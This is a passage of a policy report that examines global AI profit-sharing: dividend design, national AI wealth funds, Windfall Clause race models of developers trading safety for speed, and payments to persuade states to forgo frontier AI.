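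In Alaska, a single government checks who lives in the state. A global distributor would have to identify people with no birth certificate or bank account, avoid paying anyone twice and stop paying people who had died. It could not rely entirely on apps, because many recipients would have no internet access.

The distributor would also need a rule for children. If only adults qualified, a country of 10 million people with 8 million adults would receive 60% more than a country of the same size with 5 million adults. Poor countries tend to have younger populations, so this rule would move money towards richer ones. If children qualified, either their parents would have to receive the money for them or the fund would have to hold it for them. The Cherokee fund holds children's shares in trust until adulthood and often requires training in managing money before it releases them.

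Direct payments would bypass a corrupt ministry, but a government could still take some of the money. It could tax the dividend, cut its own spending by the same amount, or force people to change their dollars at a bad official rate. If a dollar buys 200 units of local currency on the street and the state bank gives 100, recipients lose half the payment. A hostile government could also ban the fund.

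To protect the rest of the fund if a government seized or corrupted one trust, O'Keefe and colleagues propose setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off money to any that was compromised. If a country banned payments, the distributor could set aside its residents' shares, as the Cherokee fund does for children, until it could reach them, but this would be little help to someone who needed food now.

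Corruption was the most common concern about an AI wealth fund among people surveyed by the Collective Intelligence Project. 67% wanted a global fund to send cash directly to individuals, while 9% preferred government grants or better public services. Yet when asked what they wanted for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Respondents may also have thought that a global fund could send cash more easily than it could provide public services.

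If the dividend came as a permanent right to future payments, some people would want to sell that right. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became very rich. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, which Yelizarova attributes to a public information campaign and a more stable economy. A global fund could forbid people to sell their claims. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* also discusses limits on borrowing against future payments, like those that protect US Social Security benefits.

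### What each person would receive

The table applies the illustrative windfall function to a single firm, with GWP at $117 trillion. The last column divides the same money among the tenth of the world's people who live on less than $3 a day.

| Firm's annual profit | Share of GWP owed | Total payment | Per person worldwide | Per person in the poorest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GWP ($1.17 trillion) | 0.009% | $10.5 billion | $1.28 | $13 |
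| 2% ($2.34 trillion) | 0.209% | $245 billion | $30 | $298 |
| 5% ($5.85 trillion) | 0.809% | $947 billion | $115 | $1,154 |
| 10% ($11.7 trillion) | 1.809% | $2.12 trillion | $258 | $2,581 |

A firm could therefore earn more than any company in history and give each person little more than a dollar. If its profits were 2% of GWP, an equal dividend would be worth ten days' income to someone living on $3 a day, rising to more than five weeks' income if profits were 5%. The $3 line is adjusted for local prices, and a dollar usually buys more in a poor country, so the dividend would cover somewhat more days than this.

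The totals are still large compared with other sources of money. The $245 billion that a firm at 2% of GWP would owe is about 80 times the UN fund's target and more than half of what Americans gave to charity in 2018. It also exceeds what Google and Meta together planned to spend on AI in 2025, which was at most $140 billion. People who have become rich from AI may also give large sums. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended donations. That would be $4.50 a year for each person in the world, though the donors will choose their own causes.

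A payment on the scale of Alaska's would cost far more. Giving everyone $1,000 a year would cost $8.2 trillion annually, or 7% of GWP. Under the windfall function, a single firm would owe that much only if its profits reached about 20% of GWP.

In the earlier example of a split market, one firm with profits of 4.5% of GWP would fund a dividend of about $101 a person, while five firms with profits of 0.9% each would together fund less than $6 a person. Based on their latest annual profits, Alphabet, Nvidia and Apple would together fund 10 cents a person.

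Yelizarova argues that even modest payments might buy a lot if AI made goods and services much cheaper. That is plausible for medical advice or software, which cost little to copy, but less so for housing in a crowded city, where the supply of land is fixed and landlords could raise rents as incomes rose.

### Equal shares or payment by need

Equal payments follow naturally from the idea that AI is a common inheritance. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46% of people said AI's benefits should be shared because developers built it on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. But most respondents would direct a limited budget by need. If money was short, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty.

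Cost is another reason to pay people according to need. Paying $3 a day to everyone who now lives on less would cost about $900 billion a year, which is less than a firm with profits of 5% of GWP would owe. Only raising each person's income to $3 a day would cost less, but the fund would have to measure hundreds of millions of incomes, many of them earned informally, and people would have a reason to hide what they earned. Yelizarova would begin with the poorest communities and add others as the fund grew, so the fund would not need to assess every household. A firm with profits of 1% of GWP would owe $10.5 billion, enough to pay about 9.6 million people $3 a day for a year.

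People who lose their jobs to AI have a different kind of need. A call-centre worker in Manila might not be among the poorest tenth, and $30 a year would replace almost none of her wages. Hertz (2026) suggests an International AI Dividend Fund that would pay the countries hardest hit by automation, funded by a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies. The fund would need a way to distinguish jobs lost to AI from those lost to recession or changes in trade. Governments would also have to pass the money on to the workers.

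Equal shares avoid these tests and give everyone a reason to defend the fund. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that residents of richer countries might object if all the money went elsewhere, so they suggest guaranteeing every country some projects, possibly in proportion to its population. A dividend could similarly guarantee everyone something while giving more to the poorest. If a fund paid half of its $245 billion equally and the rest to the poorest tenth, everyone would get $15 and the poorest tenth would get a further $149. In total, the poorest tenth would receive more than five times as much as they would from equal shares.

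### Why most proposed funds are national

Most politicians and AI companies that propose public funds would pay only citizens of their own country. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. As Addis Fortune (2025) describes it, the government would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and pay every American adult a dividend. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 20* that Altman has since turned from basic income to what he calls "universal basic wealth", a share in the ownership of AI.

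OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund could pay its returns to "every citizen". That would leave out foreigners who use ChatGPT. In Altman's more specific plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the American government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that these shares would be worth about $800 billion. They criticize the plan because it would gradually use up the shares, whereas Norway keeps its oil fund and spends from the returns.

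Hale (2026) reports in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the leading AI companies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) values that stake at $7 trillion. The next table assumes that each fund keeps its shares and pays out 4% of their value a year. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population.

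| Fund | Value of shares | Annual payment if only Americans qualify | Annual payment if everyone qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5% stake in six companies | $0.8 trillion | $93 | $3.90 |
| Sanders's 50% stake | $7 trillion | $813 | $34 |

An American politician can promise each recipient about 24 times as much by limiting the dividend to Americans. Other countries could copy this approach only if they had valuable AI companies of their own or enough money to buy shares in foreign ones.

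Elon Musk's offer is also limited to the United States. In October 2026 he promised "every kid in America" one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the pledge was worth about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child, and Musk had given no further details.

Anthropic has left more room for payments abroad. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which might make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached when it went public in November. If the fund divided 4% of its value among everyone alive each year, each person would get 37 cents a year. People in a smaller group would each get more, but Anthropic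 has not said whom it would pay.

Anthropic's board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares to the stake for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to publish. If each 50% increase is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions, which could bring the stake to 15%. If each is measured from the original baseline, the same rise would allow 18 additions, which could bring it to 41%.

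The Windfall Trust now does much of its work country by country. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the organisation aimed to build a global safety net open to everyone. Its founder now leads what CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls a "policy accelerator" for governments and societies. In August 2026 the Trust won one of 14 grants described in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grant will support working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and one on international coordination. This work may help governments prepare, but it is still far from a system that can pay people in countries such as Chad.

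### Buying shares in the developers

Nick Bostrom, who first proposed the Windfall Clause, has since suggested *open global investment*. AI developers would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including in countries that compete with the host state, and nobody would have to give profits away. A single country's holding might have a limit, such as 20%. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but the developer might reserve shares with more votes for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

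Bostrom compares this with an American government project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If 4.2% of the world's people hold equal stakes and the rest hold nothing, the coefficient is

1 − 0.042 = 0.958

He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so his model would spread the gains slightly more evenly. The distribution would still be extremely unequal, and people with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement. Some of them would gain indirectly, because their governments could tax local shareholders or buy shares for the public.

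But investors have to pay for their shares, and the price already reflects the hope of a windfall. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion later earned 2% of GWP a year. To receive the $30 that a Windfall Clause would provide, a person would need to have bought about $19 of its shares at that valuation, assuming the company paid out all its profits and issued no new shares. That would have been an excellent investment, but most developers will never earn close to 2% of GWP, and someone living on $3 a day would have to risk more than six days' income on choosing the right one.

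Governments could take that risk more easily, but most of those with money to invest are not poor. Hill and Menke put Norway's fund at $2.2 trillion and the funds of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates at close to $1 trillion each. A poor country would need a loan or a gift to buy a comparable stake. Open global investment therefore does more to protect middle-income and rich countries from being left out than to help the poorest.

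### Money without ownership

A dividend would leave the same people in control of AI. Hertz says of the technology companies, "They keep the means of production, and we get allowances." Huang, who works at Anthropic, and Manning, a GovAI researcher who co-wrote its report on benefit sharing, develop this objection in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They expect that by the time people need the payments, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes. If most revenue came from AI companies, citizens would have less influence over the size of their payments and whether they continued.

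Huang and Manning prefer *predistribution*, which means spreading the resources that produce income before inequality becomes entrenched. They would invest in electricity, internet access, AI skills and computing power around the world. They would also give people shares. For example, they suggest that a trucking company might hand over some of its stock in return for permission to run driverless lorries, so that drivers who lost their jobs could own part of the business.

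Training may not help much if AI systems eventually do nearly all work better than people. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI assets and direct AI systems to work for them. Predistribution would then depend mostly on who owns the assets. Huang and Manning also accept that some redistribution of income may be necessary, and that a basic income could be predistributive if it started early enough for people to invest the money.

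A global trust that used windfall payments to buy shares in the firm paying them would gain ownership slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the trust might one day offer to buy the whole firm, which would return some of the money to the firm's investors. Suppose the trust received $245 billion a year from a firm earning 2% of gross world product and spent it all on that firm's shares. At 20 times its annual profits, the firm would be worth about $47 trillion, so the trust could buy only half a percent of it each year. Buying the whole firm would take nearly two centuries, and nobody would receive a dividend from the trust in the meantime.

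Companies could give away shares much earlier, while the owners had less to lose. But shareholders have little power if someone else controls the votes. With 8.2 billion equal owners, each person's vote would have no practical effect unless a body they trusted could vote for all of them. Anthropic will own its fund outright, so the fund will not be such a body. It will be a limited liability company, which is exempt from the spending rule for private foundations and can disclose less, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while "still holding control". Anthropic says it will publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months, and it could still give outsiders a say over the money.

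## Whether profit-sharing reduces racing between developers

Profit-sharing is mostly meant to help people who own no part of an AI company, but it might also change how the companies behave before anyone earns a windfall. If the first developer to build a very powerful system takes nearly all the gains, developers have a strong reason to skip safety work that slows them down. They would have less reason to do so if the losers shared in the winner's gains, because they would lose less by finishing second.

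O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause mainly to spread wealth. It could also make AI development safer, but the evidence for this comes from mathematical models because no group of competing developers has tried it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a *capability*, *c*, which measures how quickly it could build the system without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

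The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

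Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of *g*. If both choose the same safety level, the leader wins and the second team can expect a value of (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety by slightly more than *g*, which would give it an expected value of about *s* − *g*. It has no reason to do this if

*s* − *g* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *g* / *e*

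The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *g* / *e*, the gap divided by the enmity, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity fell to 0.25, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, a maximum of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster averages 23%. The average rises to 45% with five teams, because the two best teams are usually closer in capability. Information can also make the race more dangerous. If the two teams did not know even their own capabilities, both would choose complete safety, because neither could tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race.

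### Adding the Windfall Clause

Bova, Müller and Harack add a donation to this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives away a share *t* of its prize. The firms may care about the causes that receive the money, so the donation may be worth something to all of them. *Donation enmity*, *d*, measures how much less a firm values donated money than money it wins and keeps. If *d* is 0, the firm values both equally, and if *d* is 1, donated money is worth nothing to it.

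With a clause in force, the expected values are

winner: (1 − *td*)*s*

loser: [(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)]*s*

The donated part of the prize is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so the firms compete only for the part that the winner keeps. They behave as if their enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*)

The leader's safety level is now the gap divided by this smaller number. This works even if the losing firm receives no money, as long as it is glad that some of the winnings pay for, say, medical research.

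The next table returns to the race with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and sets donation enmity at 0.2.

| Share of the prize donated | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | None | 0.87 | 0.70 |
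| 100% | 1.00 | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its expected value by promising to give away about two-thirds of its prize, because it then becomes certain to survive and keep the rest. A larger promise costs the leader money without making the race safer.

The clause's illustrative rates are much lower than this. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP would donate about 10% of them, which would reduce the chance of disaster in this race only from 60% to 56%. With profits of 10% of GWP, it would donate 18% of them, which would reduce the chance to 53%. The share stays below 50% at any level of profit, so the illustrative clause could not make this race completely safe.

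The firms must also believe that the winner will pay. If they thought the chance of payment was only 50%, a 65% pledge would affect their behaviour like a pledge of about 33%, and the chance of disaster would be 45% instead of zero. Doubt about whether a court could enforce the clause therefore makes the race more dangerous well before there is any money to collect.

### When firms would join and when they would leave

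A firm that signed alone would bear a cost that its rivals did not. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem with an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Each firm therefore compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

In the model, firms gain from signing a windfall clause in a wide range of cases. Suppose the two firms must decide whether to sign before they know their capabilities, which will fall between 0 and 2. Without a clause, each can expect a value of 0.58. If the winner had to donate its whole prize, the race would be completely safe and each firm could expect 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity. Both would therefore sign even this extreme clause if *d* was below about 0.42.

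Firms are also more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, each expects a value of only 0.33 without a clause, so each would sign if its donation enmity was below about 0.67. Firms might then sign even if they liked the clause's causes less than a rival's victory, because without the clause there is a 45% chance of disaster. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to encourage signing, since the firms might still fail to agree.

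Their third finding is that firms will rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. This is true of close races. In the example in the table, a leader that had signed the most extreme clause would have an expected value of 0.80, and leaving would reduce it to 0.40. But a leader that is far ahead can choose complete safety even without the clause, so the clause only costs it money.

With donation enmity at 0.2, the leader would do better without the extreme clause whenever the gap is above 0.4. This happens in 64% of races between two firms and 33% of races among five. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a leader who is already safe gains nothing from the clause, but they describe an early promise as highly credible. That seems too optimistic for a race with few firms, based on their equations.

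A leader's departure would do limited damage to safety in these cases, because a firm with a gap above 0.4 would choose a safety level of at least 0.8 without any clause. The people who had expected the money would lose much more.

### What if several developers survive?

The model assumes that there is a single winner, that a disaster ruins everyone equally, and that firms cannot earn a windfall without risking a disaster. For the clause to reduce racing much, firms must be competing for a windfall, even if it is an unlikely one. If they are racing for a market that would earn the winner 0.5% of gross world product a year, the illustrative clause would take less than 1% of those earnings and hardly change the firms' behaviour.

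O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause would not discourage innovation much, because windfall profits are too unlikely to make up much of a firm's present value. By the same reasoning, the clause would do little to discourage racing, which is a problem for its supporters. It would have a larger effect once firms thought a windfall was likely, but by then signing would also cost them more. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that less innovation may be acceptable when the public would bear many of the harms of innovation. This argument is more consistent with the case for slowing a race, but in making it they concede that the clause would affect incentives.

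*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that the fastest developer always wins. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5. Developers that miss the prize still have valuable businesses unless there is a catastrophe.

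In Gan's main case, the prize is half of the industry's total value. Each developer spends half its computing power on capability research, and the dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the prize were only a quarter of that value, developers would spend about 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would fall to 49%.

Gan doesn't model a Windfall Clause, but his formula allows a rough comparison. To reduce the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the winner would have to give away two-thirds of it, assuming the developers placed no value on the donations. This is close to the 65% that made the two-firm race safe, but in Gan's model it leaves a large risk.

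Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the risk in Gan's model would still be 12%, because each developer benefits fully from its own speed but ignores much of the danger it creates for the others. A rule that set one pace for all developers would reduce the risk to 6%. Profit-sharing could at best remove the contest for the prize, so the remaining danger would need another remedy.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that developers spend half their computing power on capability research. If he starts with a 25% risk, the prize explains less of the racing, and removing the contest would close 69% of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. These shares would fall to 20% and 39%, respectively, if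 developers already took full account of the danger they create.

### Paying rivals or paying the world

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two competitors deciding whether to deploy a powerful system before the other does. Tan applies the model mainly to the United States and China, but the mathematics works equally well for two firms. If the system fails, both suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it. The size of the loss therefore does not affect whether a competitor prefers to go first or second. Each may deploy early even if it expects a worse result than if neither deployed.

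Giving the loser part of the prize makes going second more attractive. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each competitor, and *I* the cost of deployment. To stop the competitors from deploying too early, the loser's share must be at least

(1 − *p*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*]

If deployment costs 1, a disaster costs each competitor 50, and the system is 90% likely to be safe, the loser needs about 45% (5/11) of the prize. The larger the possible disaster, the closer this share comes to half.

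Sharing a small part of the prize would do little to delay deployment. With no sharing, a competitor would deploy once a working system was worth about 1.1. Giving the loser 10% of the prize would raise this threshold only to 1.4, while the two competitors together would do best to wait until the system was worth 12.2. Danger may make firms more willing to sign a clause, as Bova and colleagues find, but it also increases the share they would need to promise.

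Tan suggests a Windfall Clause as a way to share the prize, but the money in his model goes to the losing competitor. Under the clause O'Keefe and colleagues propose, the money would go to a distributor. If the winner in this example gave 45% to a charity that neither competitor cared about, the threshold would rise only to about 2.0. Paying the rival has a much larger effect because it makes both winning less valuable and losing less bad.

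The two aims of profit-sharing, reducing racing and spreading the benefits of AI, therefore conflict. A payment to Google or OpenAI might reduce racing between them, but it would do nothing for a farmer in Chad. Paying the farmer instead would reduce racing only if the losing developer cared what happened to him. The designers of a clause could choose causes that all the developers value, such as research on common diseases, but these may not be the causes with the strongest moral claim to the money.

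Some developers may also race for reasons that money cannot remove. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a developer has to go first if it believes its own system would be safer than a rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%. By going first, it avoids an extra 5% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 50. Avoiding that risk is worth 2.5, more than the deployment cost of 1, so it would want to go first even if they had agreed to split the profits equally. If both developers think this way, each will believe that it is reducing the risk of disaster by rushing.

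A developer may also want to decide how people use the most powerful AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the windfall clause distributes profits but leaves control in private hands. Bova and colleagues say the prize in their model can represent market share or economic power, but they assume that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away, and the clause shares only money.

### Investors, chief executives and moral licensing

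If investors prefer developers that haven't signed a windfall clause, signatories will have less money for chips and staff, and a less scrupulous rival will be more likely to win the race. To answer this objection, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares, but they concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives. OpenAI's trouble attracting investors under its profit cap supports the objection.

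An assurance contract answers part of the objection. No firm is bound until all its competitors are, so investors cannot move their money to a rival outside the agreement. But this gives every competitor a veto, including one that thinks it is far ahead. A new company could also enter the race after the contract took effect, which would put the existing signatories at the disadvantage the contract was meant to prevent.

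A windfall clause may make a chief executive want to win even more if he directs the donations. Under the illustrative clause, a firm that earns $5 trillion owes $488 billion. An executive with 2% of its shares would have a claim to about $90 billion of the profits, down from $100 billion without the clause, but he would also decide who received the $488 billion. Someone who wants influence or has strong views about charity may much prefer this to the full $100 billion.

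The race model assumes that both firms value the donations equally. Letting the winning executive choose the causes would undermine that assumption. He might value a donation as much as keeping the money, while his rival might dislike it as much as the winner's ordinary profits. The clause would then leave their enmity unchanged, however much the winner gave away.

Each shareholder could instead direct part of the donation, in proportion to their holdings. This would take the decision away from the executive, but a shareholder who already planned to give large sums to charity would lose very little, so the prize would remain almost as attractive. An independent distributor is a better answer, and O'Keefe and colleagues include one in their design. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund are tied more closely to their companies than that distributor would be.

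A developer that signs might also use its pledge to excuse other conduct. Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. A developer criticised for rushing a release might point to its generous pledge, and politicians might accept the excuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many policies are worth having despite this risk, and that governments and the public should keep up the pressure on signatories. They do not estimate the size of the effect, but even a small one could matter for a small pledge. Donating 10% of the prize raised safety in the two-firm race from 0.40 to 0.44, so a developer that felt entitled to relax its precautions slightly could cancel the whole improvement. With a pledge of half the prize, it would have to relax them much more to do so.

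### The White House accord and profit-sharing

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company to adopt four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
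- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

None of these layers involves sharing profits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, although it acknowledges that governments may later turn the steps into law.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed. Audits might persuade developers to do more safety work, but in his model developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If every developer raised the share of computing power it spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4%. His model does not measure how well the audits would work, so it can't show how much the accord will achieve.

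Profit-sharing would reduce the reward for speed, which the accord leaves unchanged. But the models suggest that developers would have to give up a large part of that reward to reduce racing much. The accord is not a step toward sharing profits on that scale, and the companies' willingness to accept audits is not evidence that they would accept a smaller reward.

Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, for the objection that a developer which slows down may lose its commercial lead. In Gan's model, this is a real obstacle to acting alone. If one of the three developers slowed to the pace a common rule would set, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%. This fear of losing a lead is consistent with the theory behind profit-sharing, but it is weaker evidence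 that sharing profits would remove the fear, because a developer may value the lead for the influence it brings.

OpenAI's profit cap is the closest any frontier developer has come to testing whether profit-sharing reduces racing, but it was a poor test because rivals had made no similar commitment. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have moved faster without the cap, but OpenAI ended it partly because of competition with those rivals.

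A Windfall Clause signed by the six companies that signed the accord would come closer to the conditions in the models. It would still leave out every Chinese developer, so an assurance contract that required all competitors to sign would not take effect.

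## Whether payments can persuade states to forgo frontier AI

A contract among companies cannot bind governments, so a nonproliferation bargain would have to offer each government something it prefers to building frontier AI itself.

### What a government would compare

Suppose other states promise a government payments worth *P* in today's money. The payers may stop early, so it expects to receive only a share *q* of that value. It also gains security worth *S* if the agreement restrains its rivals. Its own programme would cost *C* and would have a probability *p* of producing a system worth *V*. The government should accept the offer if

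*qP* + *S* > *pV* − *C*

If the programme isn't worth its cost, the right-hand side is zero, because the government would not start it. Otherwise, the smallest promise it should accept is

*P* = (*pV* − *C* − *S*) / *q*

The next table applies this to three imaginary states. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| | State that could not build frontier AI | Middle power that might | Frontier state |
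|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that its programme succeeds | None | 10% | 60% |
| Value of success | Not applicable | $3 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Cost of the programme | Not applicable | $0.2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Expected value, net of cost | Nothing | $0.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Security gained from the agreement | Slight | $0.02 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Share of the promise it expects to receive | 80% | 80% | 50% |
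| Smallest promise it should accept | Nothing | $0.1 trillion | $12 trillion |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional weight or regulation can influence how others use AI. Few of them could catch up with the frontier cheaply. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calculates that if trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

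At an interest rate of 4%, the middle power's $100 billion is equivalent to about $7.4 billion a year for 20 years. Under the illustrative Windfall Clause, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP would owe enough to pay 33 such countries. The frontier state's $12 trillion is equivalent to about $883 billion a year, nearly all that a firm with profits of 5% of GWP would owe.

### Where the money would change least

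A state that could not build frontier AI should be willing to sign an agreement to forgo it without payment. An organiser with a small budget could therefore recruit many such states without making frontier AI any less likely. These states could still be of some use if they agreed to refuse foreign developers' data centres or stop chip smuggling, but the payment for that would be much smaller than compensation for giving up a serious programme.

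The price also rises as a state gets closer to success. If the middle power came to believe that its programme had a 15% chance of success instead of 10%, it should demand about $288 billion instead of $100 billion. This gives states a reason to exaggerate their progress, or even to start a programme in order to be paid to stop. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created a similar incentive. Chemical plants, mostly in China and India, could earn valuable credits by destroying a greenhouse gas they produced while making a refrigerant. Some appear to have produced extra gas in order to destroy it.

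For a frontier state, security matters more than money. If its government thought that a race could kill its citizens, a rival's promise to stop might be worth more to it than its whole AI programme, and it would need no payment. But if the rival continued, holding back would make the state less secure. If that loss of security were worth $4 trillion, the smallest promised payment the state would accept would rise from $12 trillion to $28 trillion.

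Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if a state refuses to join an agreement because it expects to win the race, the state behind it could offer concessions. A payment between frontier states might therefore go to the leader. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China would be offering concessions to the United States. But that lead is short, and American officials may not be confident enough of winning to demand much.

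Paying middle powers becomes more useful once the frontier states have stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

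By then, though, the frontier states might have no windfall to share. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, less than developers used for several 2025 models, and the halt could last for decades. Companies could still sell existing models, but they might never earn windfall profits. Paying for restraint out of such profits requires the payers to keep building while others abstain, which leaves the danger from the payers' own systems in place.

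### What the draft treaties offer

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafts a ban on AI systems above the same limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Article VII is a single sentence that obliges members to work together in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A rich member that was willing to negotiate could comply and still keep all its profits.

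Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one international institution be allowed to build advanced AI, with the benefits divided "equitably among signatories". They expect the institution to produce scientific discoveries first, perhaps new medicines, which it could share with every member at little or no extra cost. Profits would come later and be harder to divide. India would receive the same amount as Iceland if profits were split equally by country, but more than 3,000 times as much if they were split equally by person. The proposal has no formula for choosing between these splits.

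Scholefield and colleagues conclude that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for joining a treaty, but their recommended provisions do not include a sharing clause. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use access to hardware as the incentive, allowing only countries with certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve at most three companies, so exporters could plausibly cut off a country that broke the rules.

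Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join the coalition by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. Non-members could have chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. The draft also makes the members of the coalition's executive council, at first the United States and China, pay for its regular budget, but this money funds the organisation rather than compensating countries for holding back.

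| Proposal | What members would receive | Sum | Payer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Measures to spread AI's benefits, still to be negotiated | None | None | None in the sharing clause |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | An equitable share of the consortium's benefits | None | None | Chip controls on states that break the ban, but nothing for failing to share |
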